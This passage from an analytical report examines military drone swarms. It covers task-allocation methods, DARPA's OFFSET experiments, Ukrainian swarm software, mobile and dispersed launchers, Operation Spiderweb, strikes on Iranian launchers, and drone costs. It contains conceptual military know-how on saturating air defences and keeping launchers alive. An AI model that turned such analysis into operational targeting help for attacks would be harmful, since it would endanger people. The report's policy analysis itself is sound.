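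The biggest drone displays fail this test. Intel's light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones, a record at the time, but an external computer commanded each of them, according to *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. At a Chinese show the year before, a drone that fell out of step with the rest could land by itself, but it was reacting to its own error, and its neighbours didn't need to respond. An onlooker can't always tell such a display from a swarm, because software that only prevents collisions also gives each drone some awareness of the others.

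Russia's waves of Shahed drones are salvos too. *Drone Swarms* (2026), published by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, describes how Russian planners vary the drones' routes and altitudes and mix in decoys. It finds no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds redistribute targets among themselves after losses. Some of the decoys may relay communications, which a swarm would need, but a relay alone doesn't make the other drones adapt. The waves look coordinated from the ground because of the planning, and they can do great damage without being a swarm.

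Experts disagree about what else makes a group a swarm. Some of those Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted or cited would call two robots a swarm, while others wanted at least forty. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's own working definition has no minimum and requires only that the robots coordinate their actions towards a common goal. In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, Bates and Quick (2025) use a much stricter definition, under which a swarm must adapt at machine speed with no central controller or designated leader. That definition excludes most of what manufacturers sell as swarms.

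The looser definition is more useful for thinking about air defence, because drones that adapt are harder for a crew to defend against, wherever the computer directing them is. The computer's location still matters, because it affects how easily the defender can break the coordination.

### From horse archers to robots

The military idea of swarming originally applied to people. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's *Swarming and the future of conflict* (RAND Corporation, 2000) described it as striking an opponent from all directions, in repeated pulses, with many small, dispersed units. They placed it last of four ways of fighting, after the chaotic melee, massing and manoeuvre. A melee needs the least information, massing needs more, manoeuvre needs more still, and swarming depends completely on fast, robust communications. They thought that the technology for swarming already existed and that organisation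 was the harder part, since an army built for it would have to abolish many of its formations above company level.

In *Swarming on the Battlefield*, Edwards (2000) examined ten historical cases of swarming, from the Scythian horse archers who fought Alexander the Great to the Somali militias who fought American commandos in Mogadishu in 1993. He defined swarming as any attack in which several units, acting at least partly on their own, converged on a target. Swarmers tended to win when they were hard to catch, could strike from farther away than their opponents, and knew more about the situation. Range seemed to matter least of the three. Swarmers lost when an opponent pinned them against a river or a fort, lured them with bait, or attacked their supplies. Their record against fixed defences was mixed. Edwards's later dissertation (2004) extended the survey to 23 cases.

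Edwards divided a swarming attack into four stages: locate, converge, attack and disperse. One-way attack drones fit the last stage badly because they destroy themselves on their targets and cannot regroup for another pulse. Only their launchers can regroup, so the analogy with horse archers suits mobile launchers better than the drones they fire.

Robots became a serious part of the argument with Paul Scharre's report *The Coming Swarm* (Center for a New American Security, 2014). Scharre expected cooperating robots to bring greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed to the battlefield. Benson's US Army monograph, *Swarming Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), combined the two lines of thought and named decentralised control as a key feature of any swarm.

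The RAND writers used "swarming" to mean a pattern of attack by human-led units, but engineers now use it to mean a method of coordination. A swarm in the engineers' sense may arrive from one direction or may not attack anything. Claims about drone swarms often rely on both the historical successes of the attack pattern and the technical promise of the coordination method.

### How a group coordinates

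A group can adapt only if what one member detects reaches the others, usually by radio. Members can also coordinate by watching their neighbours, as fish in a school do, or by learning the same play, as a team does, so that each knows what the others will do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe robotic versions of both.

The group must then divide the work, and one common method is an auction. Each drone's computer calculates a bid for each task, such as the distance the drone would have to fly, and the lowest bidder gets the task. Suppose two drones must search two areas along a straight road. Drone A is 2 kilometres from the western area and 3 from the eastern one. Drone B is 3 kilometres from the western area and 8 from the eastern one. If each drone went to its nearest area, both would search the western area and leave the eastern one unsearched.

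If the western area is auctioned first and the eastern one second, drone A goes west and drone B goes east. Both areas are covered, but the drones fly a total of 10 kilometres. If they swapped, they would fly only 6. Software can find the swap by running further rounds in which drones trade tasks, but this takes more messages and more time.

This can work without anyone running the whole system. Benson's example is New York City's food supply, which no single authority plans. Thousands of separate businesses keep the city fed through their orders and deliveries.

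When a drone stops reporting, the others can auction its task again, but silence alone does not show whether a missile has destroyed the drone or a hill is blocking its signal. The task goes undone if the group waits too long to reassign it, and two drones may do it if the group acts too soon.

Bates and Quick regard keeping a shared picture of the situation while some drones fail and messages are lost as the central problem. Without that ability, in their view, even drones with excellent onboard AI will not swarm. Engineers who run large data centres solve a similar problem every day, but their computers usually stay in place and are not under fire.

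### What coordination adds

Suppose that ten weapons reach ten equally important targets, and that each weapon is certain to hit whichever target it picks. If the weapons pick at random, a given weapon ignores a given target with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten ignore it is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 0.35, so an average of 3.5 targets escape even though there was a weapon for each. Perfect allocation misses none. In general, for *W* weapons and *T* targets:

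expected targets missed under random choice = *T* × (1 − 1/*T*)ᵂ

If twenty weapons choose at random among ten targets, about 1.2 targets escape on average, and it takes 22 weapons to bring that average below one. The waste persists in larger battles. Bates and Quick imagine two opposing forces of 500 drones each, one of which assigns one drone to each target. If the other force chose at random, about 184 of its 500 targets would escape.

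But random choice is a poor benchmark, because few planners would launch weapons without assigning targets. Ten weapons, each programmed for a different target, also hit all ten targets if they all arrive. Communication in flight becomes valuable when some weapons fail to arrive. Suppose the planners launch twenty weapons, two for each target, and the defence destroys ten of them at random.

| How the ten surviving weapons choose | Targets missed, on average |
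|---|---|
| Each picks at random | 3.5 |
| Each keeps the target assigned before launch | 2.4 |
| The group reassigns its survivors | 0 |

In the preprogrammed salvo, an average of 2.4 targets lose both of their weapons while the same number receive two. Planning alone therefore recovers about a third of what random choice wastes, and reassignment recovers the rest. The gain from reassignment depends on having spare weapons. With only ten weapons, every loss would have left a target uncovered, and reassignment could only have changed which one.

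An attacker can also buy more weapons instead of better communications. Thirty preprogrammed weapons, three for each target, would miss an average of 1.1 targets if the defence destroyed half of the weapons. When drones are cheap, the ten extra weapons may well cost less than fitting twenty with reliable links and tested software.

None of this changes how many weapons the defence can stop. Reassignment raises the value of the drones that get through, mainly when they have several separate targets rather than a single shared one.

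### Central and decentralised control

In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) lists four ways of controlling a swarm, from most to least centralised. A central planner can collect every member's reports and assign each one its task. Squad leaders, who report to higher-level leaders, can each direct part of the group. The members can make decisions among themselves by voting or auction. Or they can react to one another without exchanging direct messages, as starlings do.

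A central planner has information from the whole group, so it can divide tasks well and quickly, and people can predict fairly well what the group will do. It also needs enough bandwidth to receive data from every drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare it to air traffic control, where every instruction passes through one centre and the pilots carry it out. If the centre fails, the whole group may fail. Designers can reduce this risk by naming successors, for instance by passing control to the surviving robot with the lowest serial number, but only a robot with the necessary equipment can take over.

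Spreading decisions across the group removes the single point of failure and lets members near a problem react at once. Scharre gives the example of the American airborne landing in Normandy in 1944. The drop scattered the paratroopers and ruined the Allies' detailed plans, but the Germans found the resulting small groups very hard to counter, because the paratroopers all knew roughly what to do and there was no centre to attack.

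A swarm's behaviour is hard to predict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working it out from the rules that the swarm's members follow, which is a problem if the swarm is armed. They compared several forms of control on resilience, speed, predictability, technical sophistication and the operator's ability to intervene, and none was best on every measure. They suggest that resilience and speed may matter most for saturating air defences, while predictability may matter more than speed against poorly protected targets.

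Real designs mix the methods. Drones might share data as equals but follow a leader's route, or use a central planner while the communication links work and auctions once they fail. The choice also changes what planners have to specify. In 2016 the US military released 103 small Perdix drones from combat aircraft, and Air Force planners wanted a flight plan for each one. The drones worked out their paths in flight, so the planners had to settle for a "box" of airspace that the whole group would stay inside.

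### What OFFSET tested

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (July 2026) cites a 2007 study that predicted one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even if their autonomy were perfect. By 2015, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School were controlling fifty from one ground station.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, went further with its Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. Two teams, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, built their swarms from small commercial vehicles and took part in a series of six field experiments. The last was at Fort Campbell, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, in November 2021. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) puts the combined total there at more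 than 300 platforms.

Before the DARPA experiment, Janes reported that each team would try to have one operator control more than 200 platforms. According to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*, both teams fell somewhat short. Raytheon's operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones, and Northrop's controlled 174 platforms.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), written by members of Raytheon's team, gives the closest account of how such control worked. The "swarm commander" wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the town. To have a building watched, the commander could pick the building and the tactic and let a central program, the dispatcher, choose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles then planned their own routes. Oregon State University, where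 Adams works, likens the job to a quarterback choosing a play.

When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task automatically. The group therefore adjusted to the state of its members, but mostly through one program on the ground. It would meet the looser definition of a swarm but not Bates and Quick's.

Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. The workload software classed the commander as overloaded in only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates. This is encouraging, but it comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system and practised on it every week. The equipment could not track their eyes inside the headset, so the team took visual workload from an existing model, which leaves a large gap because so much of the work is visual. On the main days of the study, the commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125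 virtual ones. Both commanders shared the shift in which the team flew its largest group, 140 real vehicles and 60 virtual ones.

The count of "one operator" also excludes many people. Some stood in the field as safety spotters and replaced drone batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Before each mission, someone had to write the plan that the commander would start and adjust.

The experiment almost entirely avoided the problem of recognising objects. Printed tags, like the square codes on packaging, stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and explosives, and a drone that read a tag looked up its meaning in a table. OFFSET is therefore good evidence that a trained person can direct about a hundred vehicles through a well-designed interface, but it provides very little evidence about whether those vehicles could find real targets on their own.

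### Whether swarms are already in use

RUSI argues that "single operator, multi-platform" describes current technology better than "swarm". One person can now control a hundred drones, but nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. RUSI doesn't dismiss the technology for this reason. Software that lets one team plan routes for dozens of long-range drones would save time in a large salvo even if the drones didn't communicate with each other.

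The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company whose software coordinates groups of drones. In late 2025 The Cipher Brief cited a Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian units had used the software in combat more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. According to Militarnyi, an operator using the company's Styx system sets the mission and the area, and the drones divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves, adjust their routes and respond to losses without a separate command for each decision. The outlet mentions groups of three, eight and twenty-five drones.

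Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. According to the article's summary, Ukraine "already uses drone swarm systems". But Fink and Westlake don't say how many drones took part in each mission, and software can support a mission that involves a single drone, so the missions may not all have involved swarms. They also name two rival products, Auterion's Nemyx and Helsing's Altra, without giving group sizes. In their account, the software suggests which drone is best placed to continue, and the operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack.

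Fink and Westlake acknowledge that they develop such systems, which gives them a reason to say that swarms have arrived. Bates and Quick wrote in August 2025 that they had seen no evidence of true swarming "anywhere". They also have a commercial interest in their view, since Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of distributed software they say is essential and still missing.

Most of the dispute is about definition and scale. If Militarnyi's description of Styx is accurate, a team of eight drones that share out roles and respond to losses is a swarm by the ordinary definition, and RUSI's label understates its abilities. But RUSI is right about scale. Twenty-five drones would exceed the hypothetical battery's 24 shots by only one, and Swarmer's groups have been attacking front-line positions, not long-range air defences. Militarnyi concludes that Russia has mass but little coordination,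 while Ukraine has the reverse. The argument about overwhelming air defences depends on combining the two, which no one has yet shown in combat.

Ukraine used 117 drones to attack Russian bomber bases in June 2025, but the attack, Operation Spiderweb, was not a swarm attack. RUSI calls it "swarm-like" because the drones used autopilot and machine-vision software. Militarnyi points out that the drones did not act as a collective, and credits the operation's success to eighteen months of preparation.

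Larger groups are coming. The Cipher Brief lists a Swedish programme that would let soldiers control 100 drones at once and a Pentagon effort to coordinate hundreds or thousands. These are still plans, and the specialists it interviewed stressed that a changing battlefield is much harder than a test range. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of military drones, said the components existed but had not yet been combined.

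### Jamming and lost links

Coordination by radio gives the defender something new to attack. A jammer that cannot stop a single drone may still prevent a group from dividing its tasks, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also identify false signals and hacking as threats. Supporters of swarms reply that this is a design problem. Scharre notes that drones that coordinate by observing one another send no messages to jam. RUSI says it is not technically demanding to make drones change route or return to the operator when they meet electronic interference, and Fink and Westlake report that many of Swarmer's missions took place under persistent jamming.

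Some of these replies are stronger than others. The Ukrainian missions show that drones can keep working under jamming, but not how well large groups stay coordinated. Fish can coordinate by watching their neighbours because they swim close together, but this may not work for drones several kilometres apart at night. A drone that turns back survives, but the jammer has still stopped its mission, which is what the defender wanted.

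Links also fail without being attacked. OFFSET's vehicles needed a clear line of sight to a base station and regularly lost contact among the buildings. RUSI notes that the video links of small drones can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, so other drones or ground vehicles may have to relay the signal.

The best protection against lost links is to give every drone a task it can finish alone. In the earlier example, a group that lost all its links after losing half its weapons would miss 2.4 targets instead of none, the same as a preprogrammed salvo. A well-designed swarm that loses its links should therefore do no worse than a salvo. This fallback works against a building but less well against an air-defence radar that may have moved since planners last located it. It also leaves nobody to confirm the target, so whether the drones may still attack depends on the law and the commander's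 orders.

### Mistaken recognition and shared faults

A single drone that mistakes a decoy for a radar wastes one weapon. In a swarm, the mistake may spread because the other drones receive the report and change their plans in response. Fink and Westlake, who are otherwise enthusiastic, warn that autonomy doesn't make up for unreliable information and can speed up its consequences.

One answer to decoys is better intelligence before launch and an operator who confirms the target. Another is to make the drones check one another. If each wrongly accepts a decoy one time in ten, and the errors are independent, two drones will both be wrong only one time in a hundred. But requiring two drones to agree also means missing more real targets. If each recognises a real target nine times in ten, both will recognise it only 81 per cent of the time. And two drones that run the same software and view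 the same decoy from the same side are unlikely to make independent errors, so the rate of joint mistakes could be much closer to one in ten.

A software flaw can affect the whole swarm if every drone carries it. Scharre argues that an opponent cannot cripple or hijack a decentralised swarm all at once, because it has no central controller. This is true of an attack on one drone, but decentralisation does not protect drones that all share a flaw. Adding more of them would not reduce the risk, just as extra interceptors could not help a defence whose radar never tracked the target.

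The usual remedy for shared faults is to mix different types of drone, as OFFSET did. Using different cameras and airframes gives some protection against a faulty part or a sensor that fails in fog. However, the drones still need a common way to exchange bids and reports, and a fault in that system would affect all of them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also report that mixed swarms are harder to build than uniform ones. An attacker could instead send separate groups that run different software and don't communicate with each other. This limits the damage from any one fault, but the groups can't reassign tasks to one another.

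## Mobile and dispersed launchers

Forty drones can saturate the hypothetical battery only if their launchers get within range and survive long enough to fire. Proposals for overwhelming air defences therefore call for mobile, dispersed launchers as well as large numbers of weapons. They tend to treat three separate claims as one: scattered launchers survive better, attacks from several directions strain a defence, and forces can combine their effects without gathering in one place. The first claim has the most evidence, but hiding launchers to protect them partly conflicts with saturation, because they do not fire while hidden.

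### Trucks, containers, ships and aircraft

The simplest launcher is a truck. In *Mass Precision Strike*, a RUSI study of how armies could use drones in large numbers, Bronk and Watling (2024) estimated that a standard military truck could carry eight to twelve one-way attack drones weighing 140 to 200 kilograms each. Three trucks could launch up to 36 drones from separate places, more than the hypothetical battery's 24 shots. An opponent would also have trouble telling the launchers from the army's other trucks.

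Launchers built into shipping containers can be carried by ships as well as trucks. Lockheed Martin's Mk 70 fits four of the US Navy's vertical launch cells into a 40-foot container. According to a blog post, *Magazine Depth, Rules of Engagement, and the Network Achilles' Heel* (2026), the Navy's most senior officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, announced a plan in March 2026 to spread such weapons across the fleet, saying "I want to containerize everything". Because each container holds only four cells, containers add more to the number of places an opponent must watch than to the size of a salvo.

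Aircraft can shift an attack to a new direction faster than any truck or ship. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) report in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* that Russian Su-34 jets release glide bombs 40 to 70 kilometres from their targets, beyond the reach of most Ukrainian air defences. But aircraft depend on bases that can be attacked. In the 2026 war, Iran damaged aircraft, infrastructure and radars at American and partner bases across the Middle East, according to War on the Rocks. According to a RAND research summary, there is no simple or cheap way to defend an air base, and dispersing the aircraft is easier than many alternatives but has "a host of challenges" of its own.

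### The race after firing

A launcher crew waits under cover, drives to a firing position, launches, leaves, and reloads somewhere else. Launching is the most conspicuous step, so the crew needs to be gone before return fire arrives. Suppose an opponent takes two minutes to locate the launch and three to assign a weapon, which then flies for one minute. The crew has six minutes to get clear. If a reconnaissance drone is already overhead, locating the launch takes almost no time, and the drone can follow the truck to its reload site.

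In 2022, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, some soldiers recalled Russian guns taking close to three hours to fire at a target after detecting it, though at other times they reacted far more quickly. In 2023, Russian units increasingly paired a reconnaissance drone that could fly for four hours with the Lancet, a small attack drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target. The reconnaissance drone kept a gun in view until the Lancet arrived, so a gun that moved after firing risked being hit on the road. Ukrainian crews began to shelter their guns in a "cold" hide between missions and to fire from one of several "hot" hides, under layers of netting.

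Moving protects a launcher from an opponent whose information is hours old, but it can reveal the launcher to one who watches continuously. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website, recorded just over 1,800 Lancet drone strikes in 2024, about 1,300 of them against artillery and rocket launchers. These figures are for attacks, not confirmed kills. Russia also targets drone crews. Rubicon, a Russian unit that specialises in hunting them, reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade.

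Distance gives a launcher some protection. Russian doctrine assigns artillery and loitering munitions such as the Lancet to targets up to 40 kilometres behind the front, rocket launchers and aircraft to targets up to 200 kilometres behind it, and Iskander ballistic missiles to those up to 500 kilometres or more. A launcher 150 kilometres back therefore faces fewer kinds of weapon than one 30 kilometres back, but its own drones must fly farther. The safe distance is growing. By late 2023 a Ukrainian spokesperson put the Lancet's range at 70 to 100 kilometres, although crews usually strike nearer targets.

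A launcher's ability to survive after firing matters in a long campaign but not in a single surprise attack, where it only has to survive until it fires. If the opponent destroys each launcher with probability *q* after each salvo, a launcher fires an average of 1/*q* salvos. Assuming they could reload, ten trucks with ten drones each would fire about 2,000 drones in all if *q* were 0.05, and 500 if it were 0.2. The opening salvo would be 100 drones in either case.

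### Hunting launchers in Iran

For decades the standard example of hunting mobile launchers was the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots struggled to find Iraq's Scud missile launchers. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that scholars have relied too heavily on a few such examples. In June 2025, after years of intelligence work, Israel attacked Iran's launchers with conventional strikes and drones it had smuggled into the country. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and the next waves contained only tens.

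The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and the results are harder to assess. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, that American intelligence considered about half of the launchers intact after five weeks. Israeli officials put the operational share at 20 to 25 per cent. The Israeli count left out launchers buried or trapped in tunnels, and the American one may have included them, which probably explains much of the gap.

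By early May, American intelligence estimated that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to roughly 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). American planners were short of bunker-busting bombs, so they had tried to seal many tunnel entrances instead of destroying what was inside. If the two American estimates are comparable, the rise from half to 70 per cent suggests that Iran dug out some of its launchers. These numbers are uncertain, and Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, told the Wall Street Journal that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

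Saturating air defences depends more on the rate of fire than on how many launchers survive the war. In March 2026 the Pentagon said that Iran's missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 per cent. A launcher sealed in a tunnel may survive, but it can't contribute to a salvo while it is there. The survival figures are also weaker evidence for mobility than they seem, because CNN's sources named the tunnels as a primary reason so many launchers remained, though they also credited Iranian crews with firing and moving successfully.

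The forces hunting launchers in Iran controlled the air. CSIS notes that aircraft and drones need air superiority to wait over an area for a mobile launcher, and that the United States couldn't count on having it in a war with China. Chinese or Russian aircraft hunting launchers behind strong defences would face the same difficulty, though this may not be enough to protect American launchers in the Pacific. RAND's *Employing Land-Based Anti-Ship Missiles in the Western Pacific* (2013) called such missiles mobile and relatively easy to conceal, but Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats the survival of the newer American launchers as an open question that may depend on defeating Chinese surveillance.

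### Several directions, one objective

An attack from several directions most strains short-range defences whose guns or missile racks must turn towards each target. Suppose that turning adds five seconds to each of the hypothetical battery's 15-second engagements. Each channel then completes three engagements a minute instead of four, and the battery has 18 shots instead of 24. Against forty drones, the expected number that get through rises from 20.8 to 25.6. Vertically launched missiles lose less time, so the effect on a long-range battery may be smaller.

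Bronk and Watling consider simultaneous threats from different directions the most effective way to overwhelm air defences. They base this partly on interviews with Ukrainian air defence commanders and do not quantify how much the use of different directions adds. Russia's preprogrammed Shahed salvos already arrive from different directions at once.

A salvo can attack from several directions without scattered launchers, since some of the drones can fly round to another side of the target, but detours use up range. A drone launched 300 kilometres from its target that first flies to a point 100 kilometres to one side of the target covers about 416 kilometres, nearly 40 per cent more than the direct route. A second launch site could save the extra distance.

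Range also determines how far apart launchers can be and still reach the same target. If the target is 30 kilometres beyond a straight front line and the weapons can fly 50, launchers on the line can spread across 80 kilometres. With a range of 100 kilometres, they can spread across about 190. In the 1980s, Soviet theorists expected that precision weapons would force units to disperse, and that longer ranges would let smaller groups of artillery converge their fire. US Army doctrine now builds on the same idea.

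Launching from different places makes timing harder. At 180 kilometres per hour, a drone takes 10 minutes to fly 30 kilometres and nearly 17 to fly 50, so two crews at those distances must launch almost seven minutes apart for their drones to arrive together. Coordinating such launches takes skilled planners. In Ukrainian military data that Bronk and Watling examined, the efficiency of some drone missions rose from 10 per cent to as much as 70 per cent when a dedicated formation ran them. They concluded that the launch vehicles could spread out but their planners, programmers and technicians should belong to one specialist unit.

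### What range costs

A drone that flies farther needs more fuel, which requires a larger airframe and a stronger engine, which in turn use more fuel. In a simplified example, the airframe and engine always make up half of the take-off weight, and fuel makes up another tenth for every 500 kilometres of range. The take-off weight of a drone carrying 50 kilograms would then rise by increasing amounts, from 125 kilograms for a range of 500 kilometres to 167 for 1,000 and 250 for 1,500.

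Faster drones also cost more. Propellers are the cheapest and most efficient form of propulsion but also the slowest. Jet engines cost much more and usually need a more sophisticated airframe, while rockets burn out within seconds. Bronk and Watling complain that public discussion tends to credit the cheapest drones with the abilities of much more expensive ones, and their 2024 figures show the difference between the two.

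| Weapon | Range | Payload | Approximate unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person-view drone, steered through its camera | Short | Anti-tank grenade | $800–1,800 |
| Lancet-3M | 35 km | 5 kg warhead | $30,000 |
| Lancet-type weapon with a rocket motor, stronger warhead and sturdier link | Similar | Comparable to an air-launched anti-tank missile's | $200,000 |
| Early Shahed-136 | Hundreds of km | 50 kg warhead | Over $30,000 |
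| Upgraded Russian Shahed | Hundreds of km | Not given | $80,000 |

The Lancet has since gained range, as the Ukrainian report from late 2023 indicates, but the table's main lesson still holds. A cheap drone can have long range if it is slow and flies to a fixed point. Making it faster, or giving it a heavier warhead or the ability to find its own target, can multiply the price.

Most modern air defence batteries move, which is a serious problem for attacking them with long-range drones. A drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour takes almost three hours to cover 500 kilometres, by which time the battery's radar may have moved. To hit it, the drone would need a seeker or updates on the radar's location during the flight. Bronk and Watling judge that seekers would raise the cost to many times that of a basic Shahed. Since many of these slow drones would still be shot down, buying more of the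 existing anti-radar missiles might be a better use of money. Bronk and Watling suggest guidance from a separate reconnaissance drone as a cheaper option. Without a seeker or such guidance, cheap long-range drones can make a mobile battery use up interceptors but are unlikely to hit it.

One way around the trade-off is to have another vehicle carry small drones most of the way to the target. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that Rubicon has experimented with using the Molniya, a larger plywood drone, to carry first-person-view drones into combat.

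### The Baltic and the western Pacific

Around the Baltic, relatively cheap drones have enough range to reach their targets. Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, is about 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad, a flight of an hour and forty minutes at 180 kilometres per hour. Launchers could use the road networks of several NATO countries to attack from several directions. But most of Lithuania is also within 300 kilometres of Kaliningrad, so Russia's longer-range missiles can reach the launchers.

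Distances in the western Pacific are much greater for everyone except China and Taiwan. Taiwan is about 100 miles (160 kilometres) from the Chinese mainland, according to Warrior Maven, but about 600 kilometres from Japan's Okinawa and 2,700 from the American territory of Guam. The same slow drone would need more than three hours to reach Taiwan from Okinawa and fifteen from Guam. An American force that wants to use cheap weapons must put its launchers on nearer islands, send them by ship, or release the weapons from aircraft. Islands have fewer roads and hiding places than a continent, and every reload must arrive by sea or air.

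The nearer islands also belong to other countries, chiefly Japan and the Philippines. A host government can refuse permission, limit the kinds of missile it accepts, or forbid launches in a crisis. A RAND study for the US Army examined land-based launchers in the western Pacific, Europe's coastal regions and the Persian Gulf, and considered their political and economic effects on relations there. Governments have reason to hesitate, because hosting launchers can make them targets. Britzky and colleagues reported that Gulf countries were still under regular missile and drone attack five weeks into the 2026 war.

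### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with short-range drones carrying small warheads. The drones could not have flown there from Ukraine (The Aviationist, 2025), so trucks carried them, concealed, to the edges of the bases. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, the places struck were previously thought to be beyond the reach of Ukraine's long-range drones.

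*Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (Chatham House, 2025) reports Ukraine's claim that its 117 drones damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that Ukrainian security officials put the number destroyed at 12. Both claims can be true if most of the 41 were damaged but not destroyed.

The trucks carried the drones close to their targets, so the drones could be small and cheap. But the operation took eighteen months to prepare, or nearly five days for every drone launched. It also depended on truck drivers who, according to Forces News, didn't know they were taking part. Euromaidan Press' *Russian Easter vodka binges delayed Ukraine’s covert bomber-killing drone strike, SBU reveals* (2025) reports that their drinking over Easter postponed the attack by a month. The attack on a fifth base failed because the munitions exploded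 on the way, according to Janes' *SBU FPV drone strike damages and destroys Russian combat aircraft*.

Spiderweb is strong evidence that hidden launchers can strike several distant places at once. It is much weaker evidence that they can overwhelm long-range air defences, because the drones took off beside their targets, never had to cross the outer layers, and attacked parked aircraft rather than mobile batteries. It also did not test whether launchers can survive a campaign, since the trucks had to launch only once. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) does not call the attack a total game changer, because it could not have happened without the truck scheme.

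Other countries can use the method. Israel, which had also spent years preparing, smuggled drones into Iran before its own attack that same month. Such an operation may open a war with a heavy blow, but it is harder to repeat once the opponent knows to look for it.

### Supply, communications and weather

An ordinary launcher force has to reload. A salvo of 100 drones weighing 200 kilograms each comes to 20 tonnes, before fuel, spare parts or launch equipment. Large ammunition depots are efficient but make good targets. When Ukraine received Western rocket launchers in 2022, Russia had to disperse its stores of shells, which, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, lowered its rate of fire but improved survival. A drone force that scattered its reloads would probably face the same trade-off.

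Mobile launchers need software updates as well as munitions. Bronk and Watling found that in mid-2023 a new drone navigation or control system in Ukraine worked at its best for about two weeks. Within six to twelve weeks, the other side had usually learned enough to jam or deceive it across the front. Launchers with full magazines may therefore be ineffective if their crews have not received the latest update.

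Scattered crews also need orders, routes and recent information about the defences, some of it from highly classified sources. Sending this by radio can reveal the crews' positions. Bronk and Watling report daily artillery strikes on drone control antennas in Ukraine. Preprogrammed drones need no control link after launch, which reduces the risk, but a late change of plan still has to reach every crew.

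Bad weather can disrupt a salvo. Ice forms on small propellers, and low cloud interferes with some forms of navigation. Wind delays slower drones the most. At 125 kilometres per hour, the airspeed that Bronk and Watling propose for a reconnaissance drone, a 90-kilometre flight takes 43 minutes in still air and 69 minutes into a steady 25-knot headwind. If only half of a salvo flies into that wind, the two groups could arrive many minutes apart unless planners allow for it. Weatherproofing and de-icing equipment add weight and cost, and Bronk and Watling expect that most drones able to fly in all weathers will have to be purpose-built military designs rather than adapted commercial ones.

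## Costs, stockpiles and the defender's answers

An air defence that stops every raid can still lose a long campaign if it uses up interceptors faster than factories replace them. Many analysts who expect massed drones to win rely on this slower kind of saturation. They assume that attack drones are cheap, that interceptors are expensive, that the defender must fire at most of what arrives, and that it cannot replace the interceptors in time. The first assumption is sound. The other three fit defence against ballistic missiles well, but they fit the cheaper weapons that defenders now use against drones much less well.

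Most published figures cover American and Ukrainian defences, while the swarm proposals mainly target Russian and Chinese ones. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* notes that there are no reliable public prices for Russian missiles. The figures are useful for testing the logic of the argument, but they can't show how long a Russian battery would hold out.

### What an attack drone costs

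Estimates of the Shahed's cost vary widely, partly because its price has fallen. Leaked documents from 2022 show Russia paying Iran more than $370,000 per drone at first, and about $193,000 each in an order of 6,000, according to United24 Media, an outlet run by the Ukrainian government. Russia then began to build the drones itself. Ukrainian military intelligence put the cost at about $70,000, while other estimates run from $20,000 to $50,000. CSIS used $35,000 in its calculations.

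The United States has since copied the Shahed. Its version, LUCAS, also costs $35,000, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, a study of American munitions after the first 39 days of the 2026 Iran war. It flies about 800 kilometres with an 18-kilogram warhead, less than half the weight of the Shahed's. The similar price of an American-made drone makes the lower cost estimates for the Russian one more believable.

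Russia also builds Shahed-type drones in large numbers. Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that Russia's order for them rose from about 12,000 in 2024 to more than 100,000 in 2026 (Odessa Journal, *Vadym Skibitsky*, 2026). The 2026 figure includes the Gerbera, which is mostly used as a decoy. The main plant, at Yelabuga in Tatarstan, reportedly makes more than 5,500 drones a month (CSIS, 2026).

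### What an interceptor costs

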